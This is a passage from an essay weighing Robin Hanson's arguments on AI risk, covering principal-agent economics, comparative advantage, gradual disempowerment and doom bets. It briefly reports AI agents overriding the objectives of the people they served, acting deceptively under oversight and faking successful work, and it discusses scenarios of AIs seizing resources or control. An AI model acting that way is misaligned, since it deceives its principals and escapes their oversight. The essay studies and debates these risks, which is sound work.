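In *Foom update*, Hanson (2022) illustrates the second step by imagining someone in the year 1000 trying to work out how to control cars or international courts. He told AI Impacts that it makes sense to build up a field only shortly before people need it. He also worried that if people raised the alarm too early, the public would have learned to ignore them by the time the danger was real.

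Hanson makes an exception for a foom. Only work done beforehand would help against one, and since nobody could know when it would happen, that work would have to start now. He accepts this reasoning but denies that a foom is likely.

The gain from waiting depends on the length of the wait. At a real return of 5 percent a year, a dollar grows to about $131 in a century but only $1.28 in five years. In 2019 Hanson expected to wait at least a century. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. Training researchers and testing ideas takes years, so someone who expects powerful AI within a decade can accept Hanson's other premises and still conclude that the work should start immediately.

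Concrete systems have also appeared since Hanson made the argument. A comment under his 2019 post *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Steve Phelps and Rebecca Ranson gave AI agents a simple online shopping task. Agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overrode the objectives of the person they were supposed to serve. Agents have since done worse things outside the laboratory, as in the attack on Hugging Face. By Hanson's rule, it is now time to work on controlling AIs of this kind, even if no foom is coming. By the same rule, it is still too early to make detailed plans for designs that nobody has built.

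### What a clever agent can take

An agent can often earn more than the job requires because the client cannot see everything the agent knows and does. Economists call this extra an agency rent. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson argues that rents and other losses from delegation probably grow in proportion to the activity, so when people get twice as much done through agents, the agents take about twice as much and the clients still gain overall. Economic models usually treat agents as perfectly rational, which Hanson describes as infinitely smart, yet they typically find modest rents. He concludes that nothing in this large literature suggests people will end up worse off because their agents are smarter.

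A simple version of the standard model explains why the rents are modest. A client hires an agent for a project worth 300 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds 80 percent of the time if the agent works and 40 percent if the agent shirks, and working costs the agent 10. The client sees only the result, so the client pays a bonus *b* for success and nothing for failure. If *p* is the chance of earning the bonus by working and *q* is the chance of earning it by shirking, the agent works only when

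*p* × *b* − 10 ≥ *q* × *b*, or *b* ≥ 10/(*p* − *q*).

With these numbers, the bonus must be 25. The agent expects to receive 20, of which 10 covers the effort and 10 is rent, and the client expects to keep 220. If every amount were ten times larger, the rent would also be ten times larger, as Hanson says, and the client would keep the same share.

The agent's intelligence does not appear in the formula, but it may affect *q*. Suppose a cleverer agent can make undone work look successful:

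| Chance that shirking looks like success (*q*) | Bonus needed | Agent's rent | Client keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 25 | 10 | 220 |
| 60 percent | 50 | 30 | 200 |
| 70 percent | 100 | 70 | 160 |
| 75 percent | 200 | 150 | 80 |

At 75 percent, the client would do better to pay nothing, let the agent shirk, and collect 120 on average from the projects that succeed anyway. The client's loss is limited because shirking is the worst thing this agent can do. If the agent could also do something that cost the client 10,000, the loss could be that large.

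Hanson says only that smarter agents are no more troublesome "all else equal." He says hidden information, hidden actions and coordination among agents do make delegation harder, and greater intelligence probably increases all three. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it. If they are right, clients will check a smaller share of what their AIs do, which in this example would raise *q*. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) cites tests in which AI agents acted deceptively under oversight when their objectives conflicted with the client's. The paper supports Hanson's view that AI control is a principal-agent problem but offers little reason to share his confidence about the result.

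Competition tends to reduce the rents that AI agents can extract. A client who can choose among many similar AIs can pick the one that demands the smallest rent, and copying an AI is much easier than training another human expert. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, therefore leave open how large the rents would be.

They do doubt that the existing literature can settle the question. They searched extensively and asked several specialists, but found only two papers in which the client reasons less well than the agent. Economists who limit anyone's reasoning usually limit the agent's. Most models also assume that the client knows every action the agent could take. When they asked the economist Daniel Garrett about a hypothetical AI that controls the climate, he replied that a client who rewards it for reducing carbon dioxide, without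 realizing that one method would kill everyone, could end up rewarding that method. Garrett suggested that economists rarely study such cases because the conclusion is so immediate. If so, the lack of papers about them is not evidence that they couldn't happen.

Hanson objected in the comments on Carlier and Davidson's post that he had never called the literature strong evidence. He had said that people who think AI is radically different from other agents bear the burden of arguing for it. He also complained that critics can accuse any economic theory of relying on unproven assumptions. That is a fair answer to a general complaint, but Carlier and Davidson make a specific one. Worriers fear an agent that is far more capable than its client and does something the client never thought of, and most of the models assume that neither can happen. Hanson can still ask the worriers to show that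 such cases are likely.

### Who enforces the contract

Hanson asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers, and doubts that cleverer ones would leave the child worse off. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* with a list of child monarchs whose advisers got rid of them. Richard III, the protector of Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, was ten years old when his chief administrator removed him after 36 days on the throne.

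The list is selective, as a commenter pointed out. Showing that a gap in ability makes betrayal more likely would require a comparison with adult rulers, many of whom also fell. Armstrong's main objection, which does not depend on that claim, is that most business agents behave tolerably because courts and police can punish them, whereas Edward V had nobody stronger than Richard to turn to. Hanson's evidence therefore applies to AIs only as long as somebody can punish them. Smith (2026) makes the same point with pets, saying that people mostly keep animals they can physically restrain, and compares living with AI to sleeping next to a tiger.

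Carlier and Davidson agree that most models assume enforceable contracts, but they think the assumption is plausible while AIs are about as smart as people, or if other powerful AIs enforce the contracts. They add that people would quickly stop using AIs that broke their contracts. This might not happen if the breaches were hard to detect, or if a company feared that its rivals would keep using the AIs and overtake it.

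Even enforceable contracts are usually incomplete, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares them to the instructions people give an AI. A contract for a crop of peas, for example, may not cover what happens if the peas are rotten. Human traders fill the gap with custom and common sense, and a court can fill it if they disagree. An AI would have to learn the same customs, and either care about them or fear the court. Law works best on agents who already accept most of what it requires, so it can't fully replace the work of getting AIs to pursue the aims their makers intend.

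### Trade with abler AIs

Many economists expect people to keep earning a living even if AIs surpass them at everything. They rely on the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that everyone gains when each party specializes in what it can make while giving up the least of other goods, and trades. If they are right, AIs and their owners would have a reason to continue dealing with people.

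Yudkowsky works an example in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), with two countries that make hot dogs and buns. Here are his numbers with AIs as the abler country and people as the other:

| | Hours for 10 hot dogs | Hours for 15 buns | Hours for 30 of each, without trade | Hours for 30 of each, with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
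| People | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

The AIs are faster at making both buns and hot dogs, but a hot dog takes them as long to make as 2.25 buns, while it takes people only as long as 1.5 buns. Both sides therefore gain if people trade hot dogs to the AIs for two buns each. The AIs make 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, people make 45 hot dogs, and the AIs swap 30 buns for 15 of those hot dogs. Each side ends up with 30 of each. If the AIs became a thousand times faster at both tasks, a hot dog would still take them as long to make as 2.25 buns, and people would still save five hours by trading.

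However, the example counts only hours of work. Suppose people also live on land that the AIs could use. Trade saves the AIs one hour, but if taking the land would save them two, after subtracting the time spent taking it, they do better by taking it than by trading. Yudkowsky compares the AIs to the Europeans who reached the Americas, for whom the land was often worth more than anything its inhabitants could sell them.

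Even without theft, the market wage may be too low to live on. A human body uses about 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. If energy were the only limit on AI, and an AI could do a person's daily work with one kilowatt-hour, no employer would pay more for a day of human work than one kilowatt-hour costs. People would still have a comparative advantage in something, but that wage would not buy a day's food.

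Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, avoids this result by assuming that AI needs scarce computing power, which people do not. In his example, a certain amount of computing can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering worth $2,000. The computing therefore goes to engineering, and a human doctor sees the patient, even though the human's appointment is worth only $200. Smith argues that cheaper computing would not change this, because a richer society would keep finding more valuable uses for it.

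The assumption matters a great deal. Smith argues that something other than energy must be limiting the supply of chips, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little. That limit may not last if AIs learn to build the factories. He also describes a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages rise while people still do some tasks that machines can't, then fall abruptly when machines take over the last one. Wages don't fall to zero, but comparative advantage alone isn't enough to predict how low they will go.

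Smith acknowledges that horses, though good at pulling things, lost out once cars arrived because people had better uses for the land and labor that horses required. Cowen had included the fate of horses in a 2013 list of the limits of comparative advantage. In the 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith wrote that the real economic danger was AI consuming the land and energy that people need, and he called for some legal limits on data centers. Although Smith is a market-minded economist, his argument for calm therefore depends on government action.

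Yudkowsky thinks superintelligent AIs would not leave people even a little sunlight. The Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, about the same fraction as $77 of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who wants it. To buy the sunlight they need, people would have to offer something the AIs value more than what the AIs could make with that light.

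This argument shows that trade does not guarantee survival, but it only assumes that AIs could take the sunlight and would care about neither people nor the law. Whether that assumption holds depends on how well people train and restrain AIs. Comparative advantage is therefore a poor reason to expect AIs to respect human property, though people would benefit from trading with AIs if something else secured that property.

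### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose control even if every AI obeyed the law. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this gradual disempowerment in a position paper. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AIs replace people in these roles, that need weakens, and people lose influence they had without noticing it. Economic power also shapes politics and culture, which in turn shape the economy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of influence in these areas could reinforce one another until they were effectively irreversible.

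Competition, which Hanson relies on to restrain AIs, drives this process. If AIs make better and faster decisions, a company that insists on human managers loses customers to one that uses AIs instead. This can happen without any AI deceiving its owner, so better monitoring would not stop it.

The loss can happen even as people get richer. Suppose AIs control 1 percent of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 10 percent a year while human wealth grows by 3 percent. After 70 years people are nearly eight times as rich as they were, and AIs control half of everything. After another 70 years people have about 1 percent. Carlier and Davidson report that Christiano had something like this in mind, which clears up part of his misunderstanding with Hanson. Christiano expected AIs to earn ordinary rents, compared the result to the way China's rise makes Americans richer, and worried about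 what would happen if a conflict came later. Economists can use contract theory to estimate what an agent earns, but not to predict what it will do with the money.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson acknowledged that AIs might save their pay until they controlled most capital. Today's AIs do not earn wages or own property, so governments could in principle prevent this by never letting them do either. But AIs that manage human-owned wealth might gain much the same influence.

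He had answered this in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, three years before the paper, by saying that such fears are really about change in general. People have voiced similar fears about immigration, new media and giving young people too much freedom to question tradition. He thinks anyone who fears that society will drift away from its present values should try to slow change of every kind, since large changes will come even without AI. This is a good reply to someone who wants today's culture to last forever, but it is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, because immigrants and young people still need food, wages and courts, so they tend to preserve the institutions that provide them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, puts this in terms of evolution: cultures that failed to keep people alive and productive used to die out, but no longer would if AIs did the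 work.

Matthew Barnett offered another reply in a comment on Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), writing that groups often lose relative power as economies grow and that few people regret that the industrial revolution weakened the aristocracy. He argued that a peaceful loss of human power could even be good from an impartial point of view. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, who wanted courts, food and safety for themselves and so maintained them for everyone. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), Kulveit accuses economists in general of assuming that advanced AI will change some numbers in their models but not the structure of society. Hanson's case depends on such an assumption, because people have run every court, army and market in his evidence.

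## The charge that fear of AI is prejudice against outsiders and descendants

Hanson answers worries about gradual disempowerment by saying that people have always feared change, which is part of his broader charge that fear of AI is a form of prejudice. He thinks people fear AI largely because it is strange, much as they have feared foreigners, and that they demand from it a loyalty to present values that nobody demands from future humans. If he is right, much of the case for precaution comes from a bias that most of its supporters would reject in any other setting.

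### Why human descendants would also be unaligned

Hanson set out the argument in April 2023, starting from three premises:

1. Human cultures are very plastic, so people can come to hold a wide range of values.
2. Over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at rates that roughly followed the pace of technology and the economy.
3. That pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold within a century or so.

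On these premises, our descendants will soon have values, beliefs and habits very different from ours even if nobody builds an advanced AI, so they will be "unaligned" with us, just as a misaligned AI would be. If the change comes fast enough, they will live at the same time as us, in conflict with us and more powerful. Hanson sees few differences between this future and a foom. In a foom, the descendants come from metal and math instead of sex and parenting, and he asks whether that can matter so much. A foom also requires faster change, which he finds implausible. He grants that a single AI would be less likely than a whole world of descendants to respect the property of obsolete humans.

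On these premises, the world economy would grow at fifty times today's pace, doubling every three or four months, or about a hundred times in thirty years. By Hanson's own estimates of past growth, it has doubled about thirty times in the last two million years. If values kept pace with output, one person could live through about three times as much cultural change as humanity has so far.

That is hard to believe, and the second premise is probably false. Values change partly because young people grow up and old people die, and faster economic growth doesn't speed up either. AIs don't have this limit, since a company can train a new model in months and copy it in minutes. Hanson accepts that digital minds would change faster. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he says people should let them change about as far as humans would have changed without them, however quickly they get there. But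 the speed matters a great deal to people alive at the time, because they would not live to see most of a change that took three hundred years.

Hanson's accusation combines three claims. The first is psychological, that worry about AI comes from a general fear of difference and change. The second is moral, that favoring humans over AIs resembles favoring one's own tribe. The third is a prediction that AIs will turn out much like us. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others.

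### Does the worry come from a fear of difference?

In his essay for Quillette that April, Hanson attributed the fear partly to prejudice against "the very idea of a metal mind" and partly to ignorance, which lets people imagine the worst. He then recorded 14 conversations about AI risk with people including Katja Grace, Zvi Mowshowitz and the investor Jaan Tallinn. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, he concluded that the best single explanation of their disagreement was how much each person "others" AIs, meaning how strongly that person sides with humans against them.

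As evidence, Hanson says that people who feel more partial to humans also tend to expect AIs to be selfish, deceptive and good at coordinating a revolt, and to place less moral value on what AIs experience. He says they also tend to credit human goodwill for the peace we enjoy, which he attributes to law and competition. He thinks these correlations would be puzzling if partiality were not an important cause of the opinions.

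It is not very puzzling that these opinions go together, since someone who has concluded that AIs will be deceptive and well coordinated has a good reason to take the human side. If the opinions would go together 90 percent of the time when prejudice produced them and 80 percent of the time when ordinary reasoning did, finding the correlation would raise the probability of prejudice only from 50 percent to about 53. Hanson himself says that causality can run both ways.

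Hanson also polled his Twitter followers. Most respondents said they worried far more about unaligned AIs than about unaligned humans, because they presumed the humans would still share far more of our values. Hanson remarked that they couldn't explain much about why. But their reason is a forecast about values, which could be wrong without being prejudiced. His followers are also an unusual group who presumably think about AI more than most people do.

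Hanson quotes a YouGov survey of 20,810 American adults in which 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. YouGov found no meaningful differences by region, gender or political party, and younger people seemed more concerned than older ones. This fits badly with the comparison to prejudice against foreigners, because hostility to immigration in the United States differs sharply between the parties and is generally stronger among older people. If one disposition produced both attitudes, the same people should tend to hold both. Hanson could reply that almost everyone is partial to humans, so party makes no difference, but a bias that everyone shares would do little to explain why people disagree about AI.

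Researchers could test the claim more directly by describing the same system, with the same safety record, to two groups of people, making it sound alien to one group and familiar to the other. If the first group judged it much more dangerous, the system's apparent strangeness would explain the difference. Hanson cites no experiment of this kind.

Hanson's account also fits the best-known worriers poorly, because many of them like new technology. Carlsmith, who takes the risk seriously, replied to Hanson in an essay on whether people who worry about AI "other" the AIs. He points out that Yudkowsky and similar worriers have no objection to AI minds running on silicon, and are generally willing to care about the welfare of AIs that can feel.

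Explaining where a fear comes from, even correctly, does not show that the fear is mistaken. People may well inherit a wariness of snakes, for example, and some snakes are venomous. Hanson's more careful version of the argument relies on a theory in *Fertile Factions*. He says people have long preferred to associate with others like themselves because such associations are more productive, and that they also favor the larger factions closest to them. He thinks we have wrongly turned these useful habits into a general rule of opposing whoever seems most different, and AI seems to many people about as different as anything could be.

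The charge of prejudice is a fair reason to distrust a bare feeling that AIs are bad. It doesn't refute a reasoned argument, such as the argument that a deceptive model could pass its tests, because the soundness of an argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Suspicion about motives can also apply to the skeptics. Hanson writes that being on the autistic spectrum plausibly makes him more tolerant of unusual styles of thought, and adds that this doesn't obviously make him wrong. People who worry about AI can likewise say that their instincts don't obviously make them wrong.

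### The comparison with anti-foreign bias

Hanson compares favoring humans with favoring natives over foreigners, a subject Caplan has written about at length. In his 2007 book *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, Caplan describes an "antiforeign bias," a tendency to underestimate the economic benefits of dealing with foreigners. He compared the public's answers to survey questions about the economy with those of economists, adjusting for differences in income, job security and ideology. He treated the remaining disagreement as evidence that the public was mistaken.

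The same method gives an awkward result for AI, because many AI experts are worried too. In a study that Hanson quotes from a press report, the median AI expert gave a 3.9 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Whether the public counts as biased depends on which group replaces the economists as the benchmark. AI experts know the technology better, but people who think AI is important are more likely to join the field. Superforecasters have good records on questions that resolve within a few years, but that skill may not carry over to a question about 2100.

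Hanson had also heard a rumor that the researchers ran the exercise on four large risks, and that AI was the only one where long discussion failed to narrow the gap. He thought this suggested that the two sides talk past each other. It could also mean that there is little evidence on the question yet. Economists who accuse the public of bias about trade can point to two centuries of theory and records of what happened when countries opened their borders, but nobody has such records for AIs more capable than people.

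Caplan's own argument does not depend on the parallel between fear of AI and fear of foreigners. When he announced his bets on AI, he argued that new technologies usually disappoint, which would apply equally if people liked AI. The parallel is also weaker than it looks, because trade with foreigners rarely gives them the power to destroy the country that trades with them. A person who wrongly fears cheap imports pays higher prices, but wrongly trusting a powerful AI could do much more harm.

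### Whether it is wrong to favor humans

Carlsmith accepts that people have often mistaken "different" for "dangerous," and says we should be very wary of doing it again. But some differences justify fear. It is reasonable, and consistent with tolerance, to keep someone who likes murder away from power. Ethics also has to draw lines to explain why people may own a laptop but not a slave. Racism is indefensible partly because the differences racists appeal to are imaginary or irrelevant. People disagree about whether the differences between humans and AIs are relevant, so calling the worriers prejudiced assumes the answer.

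Declining to build an AI is also unlike excluding a foreigner, who already exists and loses something by being excluded. The charge of prejudice has more force once AIs exist, especially if they can suffer, and Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI risk pay too little attention to some of the problems this raises.

Hanson answers the point about existence in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, August 2023). He argues that evolution made us wary of rivals who already live alongside us and indulgent toward descendants, even strange ones. Since future AIs do not exist yet, he does not consider them rivals and calls them "literally our descendants." He compares the case to a ban on leaving Earth, which someone might defend by arguing that space is much bigger, so space people will one day dominate and perhaps kill everyone on Earth. Hanson thinks that before there are any space people,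 it makes no sense to take Earth's side against them, since both groups would be our descendants.

He defends calling AIs our descendants in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*. In the general theory of natural selection, he says, anything that tends to cause similar things with the same tendency has descendants, whether or not DNA is involved, and human culture has evolved this way for a very long time. By this definition, a novel that inspires similar novels has descendants. A pebble that knocks other pebbles in the same direction also has them, though only in a trivial sense. He considers AIs unusually valuable descendants because they are taking in nearly everything they can about our culture.

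*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a blog post on the spread of ideas, argues that this reasoning misses a basic distinction, and a reader of Hanson's post complained that biologists use "descendant" to mean biological offspring. Hanson can define the word as he likes, but the same reader also asked why anyone should care about descendants in this extended sense, which is harder to answer. People's reasons for loving their children don't extend to software just because Hanson calls it a descendant. Hanson writes that natural selection "does not approve" of favoring our own generation, but natural selection also disfavors contraception, and that is not a reason to object to it. He also treats the fear of strangers as an error to correct but fondness for descendants as a guide, though both are evolved instincts.

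Under Hanson's own account of which descendants deserve indulgence, how far to indulge AIs depends partly on how dangerous they are. He says the best candidates are those who inherit most from us, most need our support, are likely to spread widely, and least hurt our other descendants. An AI that killed our children and grandchildren, who are also our descendants, would fail the last test, so we would first have to know whether AIs are likely to do that. By then, powerful AIs would share the planet with living people and would no longer be merely future beings.

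Someone can accept much of Hanson's moral view and still fear AI. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel writes in *Humble Superintelligence* (2026) that building superintelligent AI carries a significant chance of human extinction, though he thinks such AIs could be worthy descendants who keep much of what is valuable in humanity. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett considers unaligned AIs comparable to humans in moral value because he thinks they would probably be conscious. Either view could be right and it would still be unclear what would happen to people already alive.

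### Being outlived and being killed

Critics object most strongly to the step from accepting that values will change to accepting violent replacement. A commenter under *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* parodies this reasoning as the claim that, since we can't guarantee our values will survive in future human civilization, we should be fairly relaxed about being murdered by robots in the next decade. People ordinarily grow old and die while their children take over, whereas extinction by AI would kill about eight billion people, most of whom would otherwise have had decades to live.

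Hanson does not claim that murder is acceptable, but he replies that human descendants could turn violent too. He points out that working adults could kill retirees and take their savings. He asked people who feared AI more than human descendants how sure they were that those descendants, who would also be changing fast, would spare their elders.

There are grounds for being fairly sure that the young will not kill the old. Values have changed enormously over the last two centuries, and the young have regularly taken power from the old, but they have very rarely killed them as a group. Hanson would credit the law, and people's fear that if they succeeded in seizing others' property, they would be the victims of the next seizure. That fear is a particularly strong reason for restraint between generations, because every young person who lives long enough will be old. It is different with AI,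 since no AI will become human. Young people also know their own parents and grandparents, and most would object to killing the old.

### Will AIs resemble us?

Hanson expects early AIs to share our values, because companies will build them to fill jobs designed for people. He says companies are already giving AIs tendencies to value things like friendship, art, law and liberty, and AIs that help build later ones will tend to pass these on. While AIs remain a small part of the economy, he expects their values to drift along with ours. After AIs dominate the economy, their values will keep drifting with less human influence, but he still expects them to carry many legacies from us.

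Language models give this prediction some support, and Barnett also expects AIs trained on human data to share a good deal with us. *More biases of AI models* (2026) describes how *The Economist* asked 25 leading AI models questions from the World Values Survey, which has recorded morals and beliefs in more than 100 countries since 1981. The *Economist* article it quotes says that Chinese models have pronounced biases, for instance about the Tiananmen massacre. If so, a model's values come partly from its maker as well as from human culture in general. Survey answers are also better evidence of what a model has learned to say than of what it would do with real power.

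Carlsmith mainly objects that Hanson infers too quickly that AIs fitting into the human economy will have human values, though an embezzler can also fit in well at a bank until the theft. Hanson replies in the Quillette essay that people also behave oddly in unusual situations and deceive when they can, which is why employers test and monitor them. But more capable agents are harder to check. An AI's resemblance to humans also offers less safety than it seems to, because humans have often conquered and killed one another. Hanson agrees, so he relies on the law to keep AIs peaceful. Carlsmith doubts the law would hold if AIs had most of the hard power.

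Others question whether AIs will have values in the relevant sense. A commenter under *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* compares them to gray goo, an imagined swarm of tiny self-copying machines that consumes everything, and suggests that the worriers see no mind in AI to be prejudiced against. Another critic, replying to the Quillette essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says Hanson tends to treat AIs either as obedient tools or as persons with interests, and expects the most dangerous near-term AIs to be something in between. Such systems might pursue goals without having anything we would recognize as a point of view.

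Hanson's accusation is more persuasive when applied to the habit of treating AIs as a single bloc, since prejudiced people often assume that all members of another group are alike and will act together. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that clever people could probably defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a side. The same may be true of AIs. Someone replied that if none of the AIs cares about people, it may make little difference to us whether they cooperate, because a war among them could be just as deadly.

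### How much control is too much

Carlsmith thinks Hanson has noticed something important and uncomfortable about the wish to control what future minds value. But he replies that if Hanson is right that human values would drift, even without AI, until our descendants' world seemed worthless to us, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason to exert more control over it, including over future humans. Hanson intends the argument to make people less worried about AI, but it could just as well make them more worried about their descendants.

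Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't impose their values on us. Carlsmith says this is the wrong test, because nearly everyone is glad to have the values they have, and even creatures bred to maximize suffering would be. He asks instead whether the Greeks would be glad about our values after thinking it over. If Aristotle came to see that slavery was wrong, he would be glad that nobody had preserved it. But Hanson thinks that reason has had only a modest influence on how values change. If he is right, Aristotle might remain horrified after hearing all the arguments, and applying the Greek example to ourselves would mean accepting a future that would horrify us. Carlsmith suspects that the Greeks would mind the modern world less than Hanson supposes.

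A reader of *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* makes a similar point by imagining a Stone Age hunter, who would find the modern world bewildering but still recognize families, love and beauty in it. The hunter would recognize nothing in a future of spotless empty houses, maintained by machines with no other goal. Human brains have so far kept human cultures similar enough for such recognition. Hanson doubts that any fixed human core will limit future change, and he mentions genetic engineering as one way to remove the limits. That is more a reason to worry about genetic engineering too than a reason to stop worrying about AI.

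Carlsmith also questions Hanson's language. Hanson says "aligning" AIs amounts to brainwashing them, and that keeping them tied to human culture looks a lot like slavery. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling toward a button that will create Sally, who wants only to make paper clips. If you divert it to a button that creates Bill, who has ordinary moral principles, you have not brainwashed Sally. The accusation is more serious when a company retrains or confines a mind that already exists and objects. Carlsmith is still uneasy even about the choice between Sally and Bill, and thinks people who work on AI alignment should be too.

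### Cultural drift and AIs as a cure

In 2023 Hanson cited changes in human values mainly as a reason to be calm about AI. After listening to conversations in which he made this argument, the game designer Frank Lantz called him "our Nietzsche" in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Hanson has since come to see such changes as a grave danger in themselves.

In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson argues that today's cultures change more from within than they did a few centuries ago, differ less from one another and face much weaker selection. When there were many poor societies, harmful norms tended to disappear along with the people who held them. A single rich world culture has no such check, so its norms can drift. Hanson blames this drift for falling fertility and expects a shrinking population to bring innovation nearly to a halt, after a bit over half a century's worth of progress at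 earlier rates. *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* puts the figure at about 70 years. After that, he expects insular religious groups with many children, such as the Amish and the Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews), to replace the dominant culture within a few centuries. Their populations have long doubled about every two decades. At that rate, a group of a million would pass eight billion in about 260 years, though few groups keep growing that fast as they become large.

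Hanson thinks competition among AIs could restart healthy cultural evolution. Companies could create digital minds much faster than the economy could grow, so the minds' wages would fall to subsistence and only cultures that supported themselves would last. *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* describes two attitudes that could prevent this. If people love AIs too much, they may protect them from the market as they protect humans, and if they fear AIs too much, they may pass laws that bind them to human culture. Hanson hopes people will regard AIs as "neither sacred nor Satanic."

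Several readers objected that Hanson expects the cultures of digital minds to dominate the world quickly, yet finds it inexplicable that anyone expects them to exterminate humans. One argued that a highly adaptive culture would take whatever resources it could from weaker beings. Another pointed out that "adaptive" can mean that a culture spreads, that its human members have many children, or that an AI earns money for its owner, and that these can conflict. The selection Hanson wants would favor AIs that compete well, so it would favor looking after people only if that helped AIs compete.

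Hanson has not given up the original charge. He published "Don't Other AIs" on *Overcoming Bias* on September 25, 2026, and a post with slogans about cultural drift nine days later. He also wants to reform human culture deliberately. In *The End of Culture*, he suggests for-profit governments or "futarchy," his proposal that voters choose goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. He therefore accepts that societies should steer their values when the stakes are high, but he objects to steering toward the values people hold now and prefers values that survive.

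### What follows for policy

Hanson would not let people enslave AIs that might resent it, because a revolt could be terrible and freeing them would cost little if AIs earn close to subsistence wages. He opposes strong regulation now, and says he would even if he felt much more partial to humans, because he finds a near-term apocalypse too improbable. He accepts inexpensive measures that would help in many circumstances, such as liability rules aimed at foom, insurance against mass job loss, and a requirement that companies train AIs inside secure operating systems.

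If Hanson is right only about the psychology behind fear of AI, governments should give less weight to polls, including the YouGov finding that 69 percent of Americans supported a six-month pause on some AI development. They would still have to answer the worriers' arguments. Hanson also credits past progress partly to public ignorance. He thinks most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood them in advance, and that the public turned against nuclear energy after it saw that future too vividly. Under his remedy, the better people understood a change, the less say they would have over it, which is hard to reconcile with his complaint that their fears come from ignorance.

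If he is right that AIs will resemble us, companies could spend less on alignment, but they can't know whether AIs do resemble us without testing them, which is a large part of alignment research. If he is right about partiality, people should count the interests of any AI that can suffer. That would be a reason to treat such AIs decently and to be careful about creating them in large numbers, particularly for a life at subsistence wages.

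## Betting on the end of the world when the loser may not be alive to pay

Hanson's charge of prejudice depends on guesses about what people feel. Caplan would rather ask them to bet, since someone who really expects AI to kill everyone soon should be willing to. But suppose a pessimist, who expects doom, and an optimist, who doesn't, agree that in ten years the pessimist will pay $100 if people are still alive and the optimist will pay $100 if they are not. The pessimist can only lose, as iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* explains, because if everyone is dead, nobody can make or receive the optimist's payment. Better odds don't help, because the optimist could promise a million dollars and still risk nothing.

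### Paying the pessimist first

The solution is for the optimist to pay at the start. The pessimist can spend the money before the world ends, but must pay back a larger sum if it survives. The economist Garett Jones, writing on Econlib (2012), called such a contract an "uninsurance policy" because it pays out only if things turn out fine.

Yudkowsky had suggested a version in 2007. Someone who expected the end in 2030 would pay a fixed sum every year until 2020 to someone who expected it in 2020, and would then receive twice as much each year if the world still existed. John_Maxwell writes in *Less Wrong/2007 Articles/Summaries* that Yudkowsky later realized this would not work. Yudkowsky nevertheless made a simpler bet of this kind with Caplan in 2017.

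In January 2017 Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI has not ended the world before midnight GMT at the start of January 1, 2030. The terms define the end of the world narrowly:

- The world has not ended if biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth.
- It has ended if none are, and an AI outside human control is diverting most of the resources humanity could ever have used, including those in space, to things of little human value.
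- Caplan wins if a person deliberately ends the world with an AI under that person's control. He does not win if someone builds an AI and simply turns it loose.
- If life seems to be going on as usual, Caplan wins, even if people might be living in a simulation or an AI might be deceiving them.

If either man dies before the bet is settled, his heirs take his place, though Yudkowsky's heir owes nothing unless the inheritance exceeds $200. Caplan would have accepted the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he could not collect if the world ended, whatever the cause.

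These terms are narrower than what most people worried about AI doom have in mind. If AIs took permanent control of the future but left some people alive on the Earth's surface, Yudkowsky would still owe the $200. The bet therefore doesn't test predictions of gradual disempowerment, and someone who expected that outcome could confidently take Caplan's side.

Yudkowsky also said the bet began partly as a joke. He had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, one on a Go match that DeepMind's AlphaGo won and one on the presidential election, while Caplan kept winning his. He proposed to exploit Caplan's luck by having him bet on the survival of the world. He said the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance" on his part.

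### The odds behind the bet

Ignoring the joke, we can work out how likely doom must be for the pessimist to come out ahead. Suppose the pessimist receives $1 now, the real interest rate is *r*, and the deadline is *T* years away. Invested until then, the dollar would grow to (1 + *r*)^*T*. With probability *p* the world ends and the pessimist owes nothing. Otherwise the pessimist owes *R*, so the average repayment is (1 − *p*) × *R*. The pessimist breaks even when the two amounts are equal:

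(1 − *p*) × *R* = (1 + *r*)^*T*, or *p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)^*T*/*R*.

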